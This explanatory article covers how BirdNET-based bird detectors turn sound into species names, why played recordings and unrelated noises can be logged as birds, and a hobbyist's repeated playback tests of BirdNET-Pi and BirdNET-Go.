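# Why bird detectors are fooled by played recordings, and how hobbyists test them

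## How a bird detector turns sound into a species name

A bird detector is a microphone connected to a program that identifies bird species by sound. Hobbyists hang the microphone in a garden, leave the program running day and night, and get a list of detections, such as a robin at 05:12 and a wren at 05:14. Ecologists use the same technique to survey places that are hard to visit on foot. Much of this work uses BirdNET, an open-source neural network from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology and Chemnitz University of Technology.

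A bird detector can make two kinds of error that look the same in its list of detections. It can correctly identify the species in playback (recorded sound that reaches it through a loudspeaker or as a file) even though no bird is nearby. It can also label an unrelated sound, such as a squeaking hinge, as a bird. Owners test for both errors, usually by playing calls to their own microphones. Interpreting the results requires knowing how the detector processes sound.

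Three hobby systems come up often. BirdNET-Pi, by Patrick McGuire, runs on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card. Raspberry Pi's *Classify birds acoustically with BirdNET-Pi* describes a setup in which a USB sound card takes in the sound and the Pi classifies it on the spot. BirdNET-Go, by Tomi Hakala, does the same job on a Pi or an ordinary computer and also accepts network streams from microphones elsewhere in the house or garden. The PUC is a ready-made weatherproof box with two microphones, GPS and WiFi. Its maker, BirdWeather, analyses the sound on its own servers and runs a public map of detections, which owners of the other two systems can also contribute to. The standard model in all three is BirdNET V2.4, from June 2023.

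### From the microphone to a picture

When a robin sings a two-second phrase in an English garden, a microphone turns the changes in air pressure into a voltage, and a sound card measures that voltage 48,000 times a second, the rate BirdNET expects. BirdNET merges stereo channels into one and converts other sampling rates to 48 kHz, according to *Acoustic analysis with BirdNET and (almost) no coding*, a practical guide from Cornell (Symes, Sugai and colleagues, 2024). Digital sound holds pitches only up to half its sampling rate, and the conversion can't restore higher pitches that the recorder missed. So when Saeed, Mikhaylov and colleagues (2026), in *A richness-sensitive Acoustic Biodiversity Index from species-level detections*, ran BirdNET V2.4 on field recordings with a 24 kHz rate, the model received nothing above 12 kHz.

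The program then cuts the sound into three-second windows of 144,000 measurements each, and the network scores each window separately. By default the windows lie end to end, and a two-second phrase fits entirely within one only if it begins in the window's first second, which happens a third of the time. Users can make the windows overlap instead. With two seconds of overlap, a new window begins every second and at least one contains the whole phrase, but the network has three times as many windows to score. *Optimization of passive acoustic bird surveys*, which compares BirdNET's settings on 4,224 one-minute recordings from 67 places, recommends a two-second overlap because it consistently improved the results. Someone who plays a short call to a detector once, with no overlap set, may see nothing in the log because a cut split the call.

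The model first rescales the signal in each window to run between −1 and 1. This removes the robin's absolute loudness but keeps its loudness relative to the background traffic.

The detector then turns the sound into a spectrogram, a picture in which time runs from left to right, pitch runs from bottom to top, and the brightness of each point shows how much energy the sound had at that pitch and moment. A steady whistle appears as a horizontal line, a trill as a row of short strokes, and an idling lorry as a smear along the bottom edge. V2.4 makes two pictures of every window. According to BirdNET's *Models*, the first covers 0 to 3 kHz and the second 500 Hz to 15 kHz. For the first, the model takes a slice of 2,048 measurements (about 43 milliseconds) and works out the energy in 96 bands of pitch, then moves forward 278 measurements and repeats the process until it has 511 columns. For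 the second, it uses slices half as long, which follow quick changes better but separate neighbouring pitches less well. The bands are narrow at low pitches and wider at high ones, roughly matching human hearing. A large owl's hoot shows up best in the first picture, while most of the robin's phrase appears in the second.

### From the picture to a score

The rest of the task is image recognition. According to *BirdNET Model V2.4* (BirdNET, 2025), the pictures pass through a stack of layers modelled on EfficientNetB0, a compact image-recognition network. Early layers in such a network respond to simple shapes such as edges and slopes, and later layers respond to combinations of them. The stack reduces each window to 1,024 numbers, and a last layer combines these, using different weights, into one output for every label on the model's list. A fixed formula then converts each output separately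 into a confidence score between 0 and 1. The robin's window might score 0.82 for robin, 0.31 for dunnock and almost nothing for everything else. Because each output is converted separately, the scores need not add up to 1, and several species can score high in the same three seconds.

A score of 0.82 does not mean there is an 82% chance that the bird is there. Symes and colleagues warn against reading it that way, because BirdNET may be right at 0.25 for some species but is rarely right below 0.99 for others. Users can also change the score for the same sound with the "sensitivity" setting in BirdNET's phone app, which alters the steepness of the squeezing formula. Raising it from the default 1.0 to 1.25 gives faint and doubtful calls higher scores, but also lets through more wrong names.

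The list of labels has 6,522 entries. BirdWeather counts 6,424 bird species among them, and most of the rest are for frogs and some insects. A few labels stand for sounds that the model should keep apart from wildlife. BirdNET's current documentation gives eleven of these "non-event classes" for V2.4, while an older BirdNET README for the same model gives ten. Eleven appears to be right, since Saeed and colleagues name all of them: dog, engine, environmental, fireworks, gun, human non-vocal, human vocal, human whistle, noise, power tools and siren. That leaves 87 labels for frogs, insects and any other animals. The list has no label for a loudspeaker, a television or recorded birdsong.

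### From the score to the log

A detection must pass two checks before the program logs it. First, the species' score must exceed a threshold that the user sets. *Optimization of passive acoustic bird surveys* found that thresholds of 0.1 to 0.3 were best for catching individual calls, while about 0.5 was better for listing the species at a site. *A global assessment of BirdNET performance* (2026) found that the best threshold varies widely from species to species.

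The second check is the range filter, which drops species that are not expected at the detector's location at that time of year. BirdNET uses a separate model, based on checklists that birdwatchers submit to the eBird database, to estimate how likely each species is at a given place in a given week. By default, it keeps species with an estimate of at least 0.03. For a savanna site in Zimbabwe in early February, the filter left Saeed and colleagues with 455 candidate species. The filter ignores the sound itself, so in an English garden it accepts a robin whether the song comes from a live bird or a phone.

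The detector logs the species, time and confidence score for each remaining detection and, if the owner wants it, a short clip of the sound with its spectrogram. The clip is the only part anyone can check afterwards. BirdNET-Go saves no audio when the owner has switched off clip export (BirdNET-Go 2026, July release).

People judge such a log by its precision and recall. The British Trust for Ornithology (BTO) defines precision as the percentage of detections that are of the species named, and recall as the percentage of true instances that the classifier finds. Suppose a detector runs for an hour, which makes 1,200 windows, and a robin can be heard in 100 of them. At a threshold of 0.5, the log shows 80 robin detections, of which 72 are right. Precision is 90% (72 out of 80) and recall is 72% (72 out of 100). The other eight detections are false positives, meaning that the species named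 did not make the sound. If the owner raises the threshold to 0.8 and the log drops to 50 detections, 49 of them right, precision rises to 98% but recall falls to 49%.

Precision also depends on which birds are in the garden. If a great tit caused those eight false positives, the same classifier with the same settings will still report eight robins an hour at the lower threshold in a garden that has the same great tit but no robins, and its precision there will be zero.

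### Newer models

V2.4 is now more than three years old, and its successor is available only in preview. In November 2025, BirdNET (2025) published a first *BirdNET+ V3.0 model developer preview*, which takes sound at 32 kHz and has no fixed three-second window. Remaining work included adding or extending labels for people, rain, wind and engines. A later preview, which *BirdNET v3.0 Models (GPU-native full + regional catalog)* repackages for hobby use, covers 11,560 species in five-second windows and still carries a warning that it is for research and evaluation.

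Hobby software offers the new models as optional extras. In autumn 2026, Unraid's *birdnet-go*, an entry in the app catalogue of a home-server system, listed V2.4 as BirdNET-Go's default model. Users could add BirdNET+ V3.0, which by then covered 11,709 species and 16 non-animal sound classes, or Perch v2, a Google model covering 14,795 species of birds, insects, amphibians and mammals. BirdWeather still ran V2.4 in August 2026 and called the V3 update forthcoming. The phone app BirdNET Live came out in July 2026 and recognises 8,927 bird species offline, according to the University of Würzburg's *Identify birds offline* (2026).

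A playback result from Perch v2 at 0.5 can't be compared directly with one from BirdNET at 0.5, because the two models score labels differently. Hakala (tphakala) explains in *Perch v2 Models (full + regional catalog)* that Perch v2 divides its confidence among all its labels. Cutting the list down to one region therefore changes the scores of the remaining species, and users have to reset their thresholds. BirdNET scores each label separately, so shortening its list doesn't change the other scores.

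### Three questions that one log entry runs together

An owner who reads "robin, 0.82" usually takes it to mean that the microphone picked up a sound, that the classifier named the sound correctly, and that a live robin was there. But one of these can easily be true while another is false, as four invented cases show.

| In the garden | Sound picked up? | Named correctly? | Live robin there? | In the log |
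|---|---|---|---|---|
| A robin sings | yes | yes | yes | robin |
| A phone plays a robin's song | yes | yes | no | robin |
| A hinge squeaks | yes | no | no | robin |
| A robin sings, but the audio stream has failed | no | no name given | yes | nothing |

An empty log may mean a quiet garden or a broken detector. BirdNET-Go's *Nightly Build nightly-20260601* (2026) repaired a fault that had stopped birds from being detected on stereo network streams since a build in late May. The July release dealt with the audio problem that users had reported most, USB sound cards that stopped working after a reboot until the owner selected them again. In May the developers had begun printing separate counts every five minutes of the windows the model has scored, the raw results it produced, and the results that passed the checks. BirdNET-Go (2026) describes these counts as a way to diagnose the pipeline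 from regular logs. If the first count doesn't rise, no audio is arriving. If it rises while the others stay at zero, the garden may be quiet or the microphone may be dead. A full log doesn't prove that the microphone works either, because the rescaling to between −1 and 1 also amplifies the faint hiss of a failing microphone to full strength.

A person who knows the bird has to listen to the clip to tell whether the name is correct. According to the BirdNET-Pi README, the project has nothing to do with the validity of the results, and users are asked not to report false positives as faults.

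Even that listener may be unable to tell whether a live bird was there. A good recording of a robin sounds like a robin, and the detection counts as correct under the usual definition of precision because the clip does contain robin song. Some live birds cause the same problem by imitating other species. In a comment under Raspberry Pi's article, a reader recalls an Australian lyrebird that made about 20 imitations of other species in about 15 minutes. He and his companions had suspected a lyrebird because too many calls were coming from one spot across the lake. BirdNET can't use direction in this way because it merges its audio channels into one before scoring.

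## Why a recording passes for a bird, and an unfamiliar sound gets a bird's name

BirdNET's developers trained it to name birds using only recordings, including files from Xeno-canto, a public website where birdwatchers upload sounds under the name of the species. When an owner plays such a file to a detector, the classifier receives the same kind of material it was trained on, so it should give the right name. When a squeaking hinge gets a bird's name, it is because the classifier has a fixed list of labels and no general way to indicate that none of them fits.

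### What training rewards

During training, the program takes a window from a file labelled "robin", calculates a confidence score for every label, and compares the scores with the right answers, 1 for robin and 0 for everything else. A formula called the loss adds up the errors. Classifiers that score each label separately often use binary cross-entropy, as Ghani, Eversteijn and colleagues did in *ChiroEcho* (2026), their classifier for European bats. A label that should be present adds −ln(p) to the loss, and a label that should be absent adds −ln(1 − p), where p is its confidence score. A score of 0.82 for robin adds 0.20, and a score of 0.31 for dunnock adds 0.37. The program then adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the total, and repeats the process with many more windows.

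This calculation doesn't include whether a bird or a loudspeaker made the sound. If someone recorded a phone playing robin song and uploaded the file as "robin", the right answer would still be 1. To learn the difference, a network would need examples of both under separate labels, which is how engineers train replay detectors for speech.

Playing a recording through a loudspeaker changes the sound. A phone reproduces little bass, and the room and the microphone that picks up the playback add echo and hiss. But the training recordings already differ in these ways, because many people made them with different equipment at different distances from the bird. Developers often add more variation by mixing in background noise from other places, as Rauch, Schwinger and colleagues (2024) describe in *BirdSet*, which presents a large public collection of bird recordings. Developers want the network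 to give a bird the same name under all these conditions, so it is probably also insensitive to much of what could reveal a loudspeaker.

The name "robin" is correct for a recording of robin song, but how often it indicates a live robin depends on what usually produces that song near the microphone. Suppose live robins sing in a garden for 30 minutes a day and a phone plays robin song for 10. If the classifier recognises both equally well, 75% of its correct robin detections come from live birds. The figure is 100% on a day without playback and zero during a playback test with no robins around. The classifier can give a detection a score of 0.99 in all three cases.

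The labels on training files are also imprecise. A file labelled "robin" usually doesn't note when the robin sings, and the rest of it may contain other sounds. *Unsupervised outlier detection to improve bird audio dataset labels* (2025) lists other birds, other animals and human-made sounds among the contents that don't match the label. If a window that contains only a passing car enters the training set as "robin", the network is trained to identify the car as a robin. According to Rauch and colleagues, developers usually search the files for bird sound first and cut their windows there. That should remove the car, but it can leave a wren singing in the background.

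### A fixed list of answers

A closed-set classifier can answer only with labels from a fixed list. BirdNET is one, and Ghani and colleagues write that most systems for recognising animal sounds are too. BirdNET's list includes some non-wildlife sounds, such as engines and fireworks, but it has no label for a hinge. How a classifier scores such a sound depends partly on the formula that turns the network's raw outputs into scores.

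The raw output for a label, usually written z, can be any positive or negative number. A sigmoid converts each output separately:

score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here e is the constant 2.718. An output of 0 gives a score of 0.5, large positive outputs give scores near 1, and large negative outputs give scores near 0. The other common formula, the softmax, makes all the labels share a total of 1:

score = eᶻ for that label / the sum of eᶻ over all labels

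Suppose a microphone picks up a penguin's call, and a classifier with three labels produces raw outputs of 4 for penguin, −0.5 for loon (a northern diving bird) and −1 for goose. Penguins don't live near this detector, but loons and geese do, so the software removes the penguin label.

| Label | Raw output | Sigmoid | Softmax over all three | Softmax without penguin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penguin | 4 | 0.98 | 0.98 | removed |
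| Loon | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.62 |
| Goose | −1 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.38 |

With the sigmoid, removing the penguin leaves the other two scores unchanged. At a threshold of 0.7, the log stays empty, which is correct because no local bird called. With the softmax, the loon's score rises from 0.01 to 0.62, and at a threshold of 0.6 the log would show a loon.

A softmax over two labels depends only on the difference between their raw outputs, so the loon's 0.62 doesn't measure how well the loon fits the sound. The difference here is 0.5, and outputs of −10 and −10.5 would give the loon the same score. If the loon were the only label left, it would score 1.00 for any sound. Software can avoid this problem by calculating the softmax over the full list of labels and hiding the penguin afterwards, which keeps the loon at 0.01.

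BirdNET uses a sigmoid, which scores each label separately. Hexeberg, Chitre and colleagues (2025), in *Localized time-frequency representation learning for bioacoustic classification in complex soundscapes*, found that BirdNET occasionally gave the maximum score of 1.0 to more than one species, so they had to choose between the tied names at random. The same network can be used with different formulas. The version of Perch v2 that Hakala packaged for hobbyists divides its confidence among its labels, while Schwinger, McEwen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers*, converted Perch v2's raw outputs with a sigmoid.

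Even with a sigmoid, the detector can log the wrong local bird. If the loon's raw output in the example were 1.5, the loon would score 0.82 and the penguin 0.98. Once the range filter dropped the penguin, the log would show only the loon. The loon's score would still be 0.82, but the owner couldn't see that another bird had scored higher. Symes and colleagues recommend regional species lists because they stop BirdNET from naming a similar-sounding species from far away. That works when the local bird is the right answer, but when the sound comes from a penguin video, the filter removes the correct name.

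A shorter species list still reduces false positives from random noise, because every label is another chance for one. Suppose, for illustration, that a strange noise has a 1 in 10,000 chance of pushing any one label over the threshold, and that the labels behave independently. With all 6,522 labels, there is a 48% chance that at least one passes. With the 455 species that the range filter left for the savanna site in Zimbabwe, the chance is about 4%. The actual figures would differ because real labels aren't independent: similar species tend to score high together. Any false positive that remains will have the name of a bird that could plausibly be there, which makes it harder for the owner to spot.

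### Three situations that "out of distribution" can mean

Researchers call an input "out of distribution" when it differs from a classifier's training data. People also use the phrase loosely for anything a detector shouldn't be picking up. With bird detectors, that looser use lumps together a species outside its range, a sound outside the label list, and a known call under unfamiliar recording conditions.

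The classifier may be able to recognize a species that is out of range. BirdNET probably has a label for the African penguin, since BirdWeather, a site that runs on BirdNET, has a species page titled *African Penguin*, though the page doesn't prove it. If the label exists, a video of African penguins mainly tests the range filter. The detector should report "African penguin" with the filter off and log nothing with it on.

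A penguin label also helps keep the detector from giving penguin calls another bird's name. In training, the right answer for "loon" was 0 in every window labelled as penguin, so the loss pushed the loon output down whenever a penguin called. The detector gets no such correction for the calls of a species missing from the training data.

Ghani and colleagues tested how a bat classifier labels species it wasn't trained on. They trained a separate version of their 35-species classifier without Kuhl's pipistrelle and the Madeira pipistrelle, leaving 33 species and a label for noise, and ran it on all their recordings of the two missing bats. Of 44 twenty-second segments of the Madeira pipistrelle, 41 scored highest as the common pipistrelle, a close relative. Results for the 803 segments of Kuhl's pipistrelle were more scattered. The most frequent top match was Nathusius' pipistrelle, with 300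 segments. The noise label was of little use as a "none of these" answer, since at most three of the Madeira segments can have gone to it.

This is good evidence that an unlisted animal tends to get the name of a similar listed one, but weaker evidence about what a detector would log, because Ghani and colleagues counted the highest-scoring label in each segment however low its score. A score threshold might have removed some of the wrong names.

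Models also differ in which sounds they list. *DeepForestSound* (2026), which compares detectors on recordings from Kibale National Park in Uganda, tests BirdNET only on birds because BirdNET doesn't detect the other animals in the study. Perch v2 has a broader list. The range filter can't recognise an unlisted sound because it uses only the name from the classifier, which is already wrong.

Even a species on the list can make a sound that was not in the classifier's training data. Hexeberg and colleagues trained their own classifier on seven calls of the large-tailed nightjar, all from one 15-second recording made in Singapore. It detected the bird in 66 of 112 recordings from other countries. Of the 46 recordings it missed, 17 contained a type of call absent from the training data.

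Unfamiliar recording conditions are a separate and permanent problem for field detectors. Most training files are focal recordings, in which a person points a directional microphone at one bird. A garden detector records soundscapes, in which a fixed microphone picks up sound from all sides, including distant birds that overlap with wind, traffic and each other. Rauch and colleagues deliberately reproduce this mismatch, using over 6,800 hours of focal recordings for training and over 400 hours of soundscapes for testing. They call it covariate shift, meaning that the sounds going into the classifier change while the correct names for them stay the same.

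Hexeberg and colleagues' results suggest how much recording conditions can affect BirdNET's performance. They measured it with F1, which combines precision and recall into a score from 0 to 1. The standard BirdNET V2.4 scored 0.62 on ordinary three-second windows, mostly from Xeno-canto recordings from Singapore. They also cut single calls out of the recordings, filtered away the sound at other pitches, and placed each call in three seconds of quiet background. BirdNET scored 0.27 on these clips. The species were the same, but the cutting also removed neighbouring phrases that help identify a bird, so the unfamiliar presentation can't explain the whole drop. When they trained a new last stage for BirdNET on local recordings, its F1 on ordinary windows rose to 0.88.

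Playback can fall on either side of this divide. A clean focal recording played from a phone held close to the microphone may sound closer to the training data than a live robin 40 metres away in the wind. Moving the loudspeaker back makes the playback less like the training data, which is why *Bird-Call Recognition Across Distance* (2026) uses known calls from 20 species at seven distances, from 1 to 48 feet.

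### Why an unfamiliar sound can score high

The arithmetic of a classifier's last layer doesn't guarantee low confidence scores for a sound unlike anything in its training. BirdNET reduces each window of audio to 1,024 numbers before it calculates the outputs, but two numbers are enough to show the problem.

Suppose that in training, robin windows cluster around the point (2, 1) and all other windows around (−2, 1). Only the first number separates the two groups, so the detector learns to compute the raw output for robin as twice that number. A typical robin window then gets an output of 4 and a score of 0.98, while a typical window of any other sound gets an output of −4 and a score of 0.02.

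A squeaking hinge lands at (5, −20). Its second number is far outside the training data, but the rule doesn't use it. The raw output is 10 and the score is 0.99995, higher than a typical robin's. Training produced a line between two groups, and the score rises with distance from that line on the robin side, even far from any robin in the training data.

The network can also give an unfamiliar sound, such as a hinge, numbers similar to a bird's, because it keeps the differences that helped it separate its training labels and may discard others. When Hexeberg and colleagues ran their classifier on continuous recordings, they expected that many sounds might be close to known classes in this way and cause false positives. They added a separate filter for non-bird sound and a label for the noises that most resembled birds.

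An owner can't tell from either route how often confident errors occur. BirdNET rescales every window to the same loudness range, so inputs can't grow without limit. For many strange sounds, it will reject every label and log nothing.

Average performance isn't conclusive either. Chen and Yin (2025) write that programs for detecting sound events often give overconfident predictions in open environments. Schwinger and colleagues found more varied results when they tested the calibration of bird classifiers, meaning how closely their scores match their accuracy. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 80% of its detections at a score of 0.8 are right. Across seven expert-labelled sets of field recordings, Perch v2 and ConvNeXt were slightly underconfident overall, while AudioProtoPNet and BirdMAE were overconfident. Perch v2's average gap between score and accuracy was about 1 percentage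 point in one of these sets but 16 in another. Schwinger and colleagues left BirdNET out because its training data overlapped with the test recordings.

They also tried two simple corrections. Temperature scaling divides every raw output by a number T before applying the sigmoid. With T = 2, the penguin score in the earlier example drops from 0.98 to 0.88 and the loon score rises from 0.38 to 0.44. Scores move towards 0.5 but never cross it. Platt scaling also adds a constant to the output, so it can shift all of a label's scores up or down. When they fitted a separate Platt correction for each species on the first ten minutes of a dataset's labelled recordings, calibration improved in nearly every combination of model and dataset.

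This could make a score of 0.8 easier for an owner to interpret, but it wouldn't stop the hinge from being detected as a robin. Both corrections leave the ranking of each species' windows by score unchanged, so if the hinge scored higher than most real robins before the correction, it still does afterwards. Any threshold that removes the hinge also removes those robins.

### How a program can flag unfamiliar sound

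An out-of-distribution detector is an extra check that scores how familiar each input looks and flags inputs whose scores are on the wrong side of a limit. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reviews the usual methods, some of which use the classifier's outputs while others measure distance from the training data.

The simplest method takes the highest score over all labels and flags the sound if that score is low. A common version uses softmax scores. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) describes another, maximum logit, which uses the largest raw output. If the raw outputs for loon and goose are −0.5 and −1, the maximum logit is −0.5. If they are −10 and −10.5, it is −10. The highest softmax score is 0.62 in both cases.

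The energy method also uses the raw outputs, but it combines them all by taking the logarithm of the sum of eᶻ. In the penguin example, this gives 4.02 with all three labels. Without the penguin label it gives −0.03, which correctly indicates that none of the remaining labels fits well. For outputs of −10 and −10.5 it gives −9.53. Softmax loses this information when it divides by the sum.

Neither method would catch the hinge at (5, −20). Its raw output for robin is 10, so it looks more familiar than a typical robin, whose output is 4. Distance-based methods do better because they compare a sound with the training examples. One version measures the straight-line distance to, say, the fifth-closest training example. The hinge is about 21 units from the centre of the robins, and if most robins lie within 1 or 2 units of that centre, a distance limit of 5 would flag it. The Mahalanobis distance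 adjusts for how widely a class spreads in each direction, so 3 units count for less in a direction where robins vary a lot.

These comparisons use embeddings, the network's internal numbers for each window. In *Clustering and novel class recognition*, Kather, Ghani and Stowell (2025) compared the embeddings of 15 animal-sound models, partly because ordinary accuracy figures cover only the species a model was trained to name.

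No single method of detecting unfamiliar inputs is best in every case. *Open-Set Recognition of Novel Species in Biodiversity Monitoring* (2025) compares 37 ways of spotting unknown insect species in photographs and finds that plain softmax scores remain a strong baseline. In image tests in *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (2025), two methods did worse on unfamiliar pictures that resembled the training images than on very different ones, such as handwritten digits. The highest-softmax method averaged 88.0 and 90.7 out of 100, respectively, and a Mahalanobis method averaged 84.2 and 89.7. If the same is true of sound, a thrush missing from the detector's species list will be harder to flag than a power drill. *Beyond the Class Subspace* adds that these methods get worse when all the training data come from one narrow field, such as medical scans. Methods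 trained mostly on birdsong may have the same weakness, although that paper's examples are all images.

Tests on animal sounds suggest something similar. In 2022, Mallory Morgan and Jonas Braasch adapted a bird classifier to mark low-certainty clips as unknown and send them to a person. The American Institute of Physics quotes Morgan as saying that methods that worked for one type of unknown were much weaker for the other. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined two measures of unfamiliarity to reject unknown bird sounds across different collections, and reported the highest weighted accuracy among existing methods on a public dataset. *Acoustic recognition of individuals in closed and open bird populations* (Huang, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) extended models that recognised individual birds of known species so that they could also detect new individuals.

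Ghani and colleagues took another approach to the bats missing from their classifier's species list. The classifier also names the genus (a group of closely related species), and a lookup table supplies the species wherever only one member of that genus lives. With the location set to Madeira, this gave the right name for 95% of the Madeira pipistrelle recordings. For Kuhl's pipistrelle, the team set the location to the Italian island of Pantelleria, although none of the recordings came from there, and the name was right for 70% of them. Unlike BirdNET's range filter, which uses location to remove names, the table uses it to supply a name that the classifier doesn't have. The full system gains only six species this way.

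None of these methods reliably detects playback. They measure how much a sound differs from the training data, and a good recording of a robin, played clearly, closely resembles the robins in that data. A threshold strict enough to flag the recording would probably also flag live robins singing through rain or from the far end of the garden.

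## Home tests with one call played over and over

Playing the same call to a detector many times may test how the call is sent as well as how reliable the detector is. In autumn 2025, an English hobbyist gave a detector 30 apparently identical copies of a chiffchaff call and got very different confidence scores. When he changed how he sent the call but kept the same classifier, all 30 scores matched to two decimal places.

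### A garden recording played five times

The tests began as a comparison of two programs. In *BirdNet Systems Testing #1* (2025), the blogger Captain Bodgit describes a BirdNET-Pi that had run in his loft for about two years, with a microphone 5 metres up in the end of a bamboo cane. He fed its audio stream to two more Raspberry Pis, one running BirdNET-Pi and the other BirdNET-Go, both with BirdNET V2.4. On 3 September, one BirdNET-Pi system logged 36 detections of 10 species and the other logged 37 of 11. The main system in the loft reported a hooded crow and a golden plover that neither test system reported. BirdNET-Go reported eight species, including a common scoter that the other two systems did not report.

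At least one species detected in the garden, the swift, probably came from a recording. Swifts had left the area by September, but a swift caller (a loudspeaker that plays swift calls to attract nesting birds) was still running in a box on the north wall.

To see how much of the disagreement came from the software, the blogger recorded 40 to 45 minutes of the stream on a laptop and played the file to BirdNET-Go five times. BirdNET-Go logged 11 to 13 detections per run. Collared dove appeared in three runs, blue tit in two and wood pigeon in one.

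Small changes in score can produce this result. With the blogger's one-second overlap, BirdNET-Go scored a new window every two seconds, or at least 1,200 windows per run. It logged only detections above his threshold of 0.7, so a wood pigeon that scored 0.72 in one run and 0.68 in the next would be logged only the first time. He couldn't match detections between runs by time, so his figures don't show how much the score of any one call changed.

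BirdNET-Go's log can also depend on the program's earlier detections. Unraid lists optional filters that wait for a repeat detection and adjust the threshold for each species. A reader who had run both programs on one feed commented under the post that BirdNET-Go lowers its threshold for species it detects repeatedly. If that feature was on, the program may have applied a different threshold to later replays than to the first.

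The blogger then raised the overlap from one second to two, and the numbers of detections and species both fell. If the stream starts at the same point, windows that used to start at 0, 2 and 4 seconds now start at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds. This keeps all the old windows, so a call's highest score can only stay the same or rise. The loss must therefore have come from something other than the network alone, such as a different starting point, a computer that couldn't keep up, or the rules BirdNET-Go applies after scoring.

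His surprise at the drop was reasonable, since the usual advice is to overlap windows by two seconds. But overlapping adds windows, and each one is another chance for a false positive. Fairbairn, Burmeister and colleagues (2025), in *BirdNET can be as good as experts for acoustic bird monitoring*, tested an older model, V2.2, on 15.5 hours of recordings from a Munich rooftop. Averaged over the other settings, F1 (which combines precision and recall) was 0.551 without overlap, 0.552 at one second, 0.528 at two and 0.446 at 2.9. Yet their best species lists for single minutes used a two-second overlap with a fairly high threshold of 0.54, which removes many of the extra false positives.

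### Thirty copies of one chiffchaff call

For *BirdNet Systems Testing #3* (2025), the blogger Captain Bodgit played a single call to two test systems. He took a chiffchaff's winter call, one short note, from his main system's recordings and trimmed the clip to about three seconds. He then used the audio program ffmpeg to make an MP3 file of 30 copies, separated by 30-second gaps. He streamed the file to both systems and eventually lowered their thresholds to 0.05 so that even weak detections would appear.

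The systems generally logged 23 to 30 of the 30 calls. Confidence scores averaged about 40% on BirdNET-Pi and 54% on BirdNET-Go. Some wrong species scored higher than the weakest chiffchaff detections.

He amplified the file by 24 decibels, about 16 times the amplitude, and got similar results, as expected because BirdNET rescales every window. More overlap didn't help either. Finally, he put his phone in a box with a Bluetooth speaker and played the recordings to whoBIRD, an Android app that runs BirdNET's model. The results were still similar, so he concluded that he couldn't blame his audio stream.

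The boxed phone makes the home network an unlikely cause, since the sound no longer travelled over it. But the speaker was playing the same test recordings, and the app still had to cut the sound into windows, so any problem with the file or with where the calls fell in those windows would have remained.

### Thirty identical scores

The blogger later compared his repeated runs and noticed that the same scores kept appearing in the same order. Captain Bodgit's *Another day, another opinion* describes how he then wrote a short Python program that streamed a single copy of the call, stopped, and started again, 30 times in all. BirdNET-Pi logged 30 detections, each at exactly 93.43%. He was so surprised that he thought something was broken or stuck.

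| Sound sent | System | Calls logged | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One file with 30 copies | BirdNET-Pi | usually 23 to 30 | about 40% | about 18 points |
| One file with 30 copies | BirdNET-Go | usually 23 to 30 | about 54% | about 15 points |
| One clip streamed 30 times | BirdNET-Pi | 30 | 93.43% | 0 |

Identical scores are expected because a network's weights don't change after training, so the same 144,000 measurements always produce the same score. No live bird would repeat a call exactly 30 times in a row, but the network can't detect the repetition because it keeps no memory of earlier windows.

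Science Camp TUI's *Code Snippets*, a set of teaching examples adapted from BirdNET's analysis program, shows how little of the analysis is random. The code cuts the sound at fixed intervals, runs the model and applies the sigmoid formula. It uses random numbers only to fill a window that is too short, such as one at the end of a file, and it starts the random generator from the same number every time, so the filler noise is the same on every run.

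The software around a network can still be inconsistent. *Audio file re-analysis occasionally leads to different results* describes a five-second bat recording that produced no detections one day and several species the next. MWeber, who wrote it, suspected that the program was carrying over data from earlier work. Testing one file repeatedly is a good way to find such a fault.

BirdNET-Go couldn't run the 30-stream test because it couldn't handle a stream that kept stopping and starting. An AI assistant attributed this to the way the program handles network connections. The failure isn't evidence of how well BirdNET-Go recognises chiffchaffs.

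### Different copies or different positions

The blogger thinks the earlier variation came from the file: ffmpeg made small differences between the copies, too slight for him to hear, and BirdNET scored each version consistently. MP3 compression could easily create such differences, because it processes sound in short blocks and discards detail that listeners are unlikely to miss, and each copy of the call falls differently across the blocks. BirdNET Team's *Detect Birds Internals*, the guide to a related tool, warns that formats like MP3 may reduce recall, especially for faint or high-pitched calls.

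Another possible cause is window alignment, meaning where the call falls within the window. ChatGPT had already suggested this when it reviewed Captain Bodgit's first tests. He reproduces the review in *BirdNet Systems Testing #2* (2025) but never tested alignment separately.

If the clip lasts 3.2 seconds and the gap is 30 seconds, a new copy starts every 33.2 seconds. Windows start every 3 seconds, and 33.2 seconds is eleven windows plus 0.2 seconds, so each copy starts 0.2 seconds later in its window than the one before. After 15 copies these shifts add up to 3 seconds, a copy again starts at the same point in a window as the first, and the pattern of scores should recur. With the blogger's overlap settings, which started a window every two seconds or every second, the pattern would recur after five copies.

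Alignment can matter even when no window cuts through the call. With an overlap of one second, any call shorter than a second fits inside at least one window, but its position in the window still varies, as does the mix of background noise and silence around it. If a window catches only the noisy edge of the clip, BirdNET amplifies that noise to full strength, which might explain some of the wrong species.

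A change of position shouldn't matter in principle. As *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis* (2026) explains, moving a sound along the time axis doesn't change what the sound is. Image-recognition networks only partly respect this, because they shrink the picture in steps. One common step, max pooling, divides each row into pairs and keeps the larger number of each pair. Here a short note appears as two bright points, each with a value of 9:

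| Position of the note | Row of the picture | After max pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 0 9 9 0 0 | 0 9 0 |
| One column later | 0 0 0 9 9 0 | 0 9 9 |
| Two columns later | 0 0 0 0 9 9 | 0 0 9 |

A shift of one column makes the note look twice as long to the next layer, while a shift of two restores its original shape. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) found this pattern in image networks, whose accuracy peaked when the shift matched the pooling step and dropped in between. BirdNET's network is modeled on EfficientNetB0, which also shrinks its pictures in steps, though by a different operation. Shifting a call by 0.2 seconds moves it about 34.5 columns in BirdNET's low-frequency spectrogram, so even before the network shrinks it, the new spectrogram isn't an exact copy of the original moved sideways.

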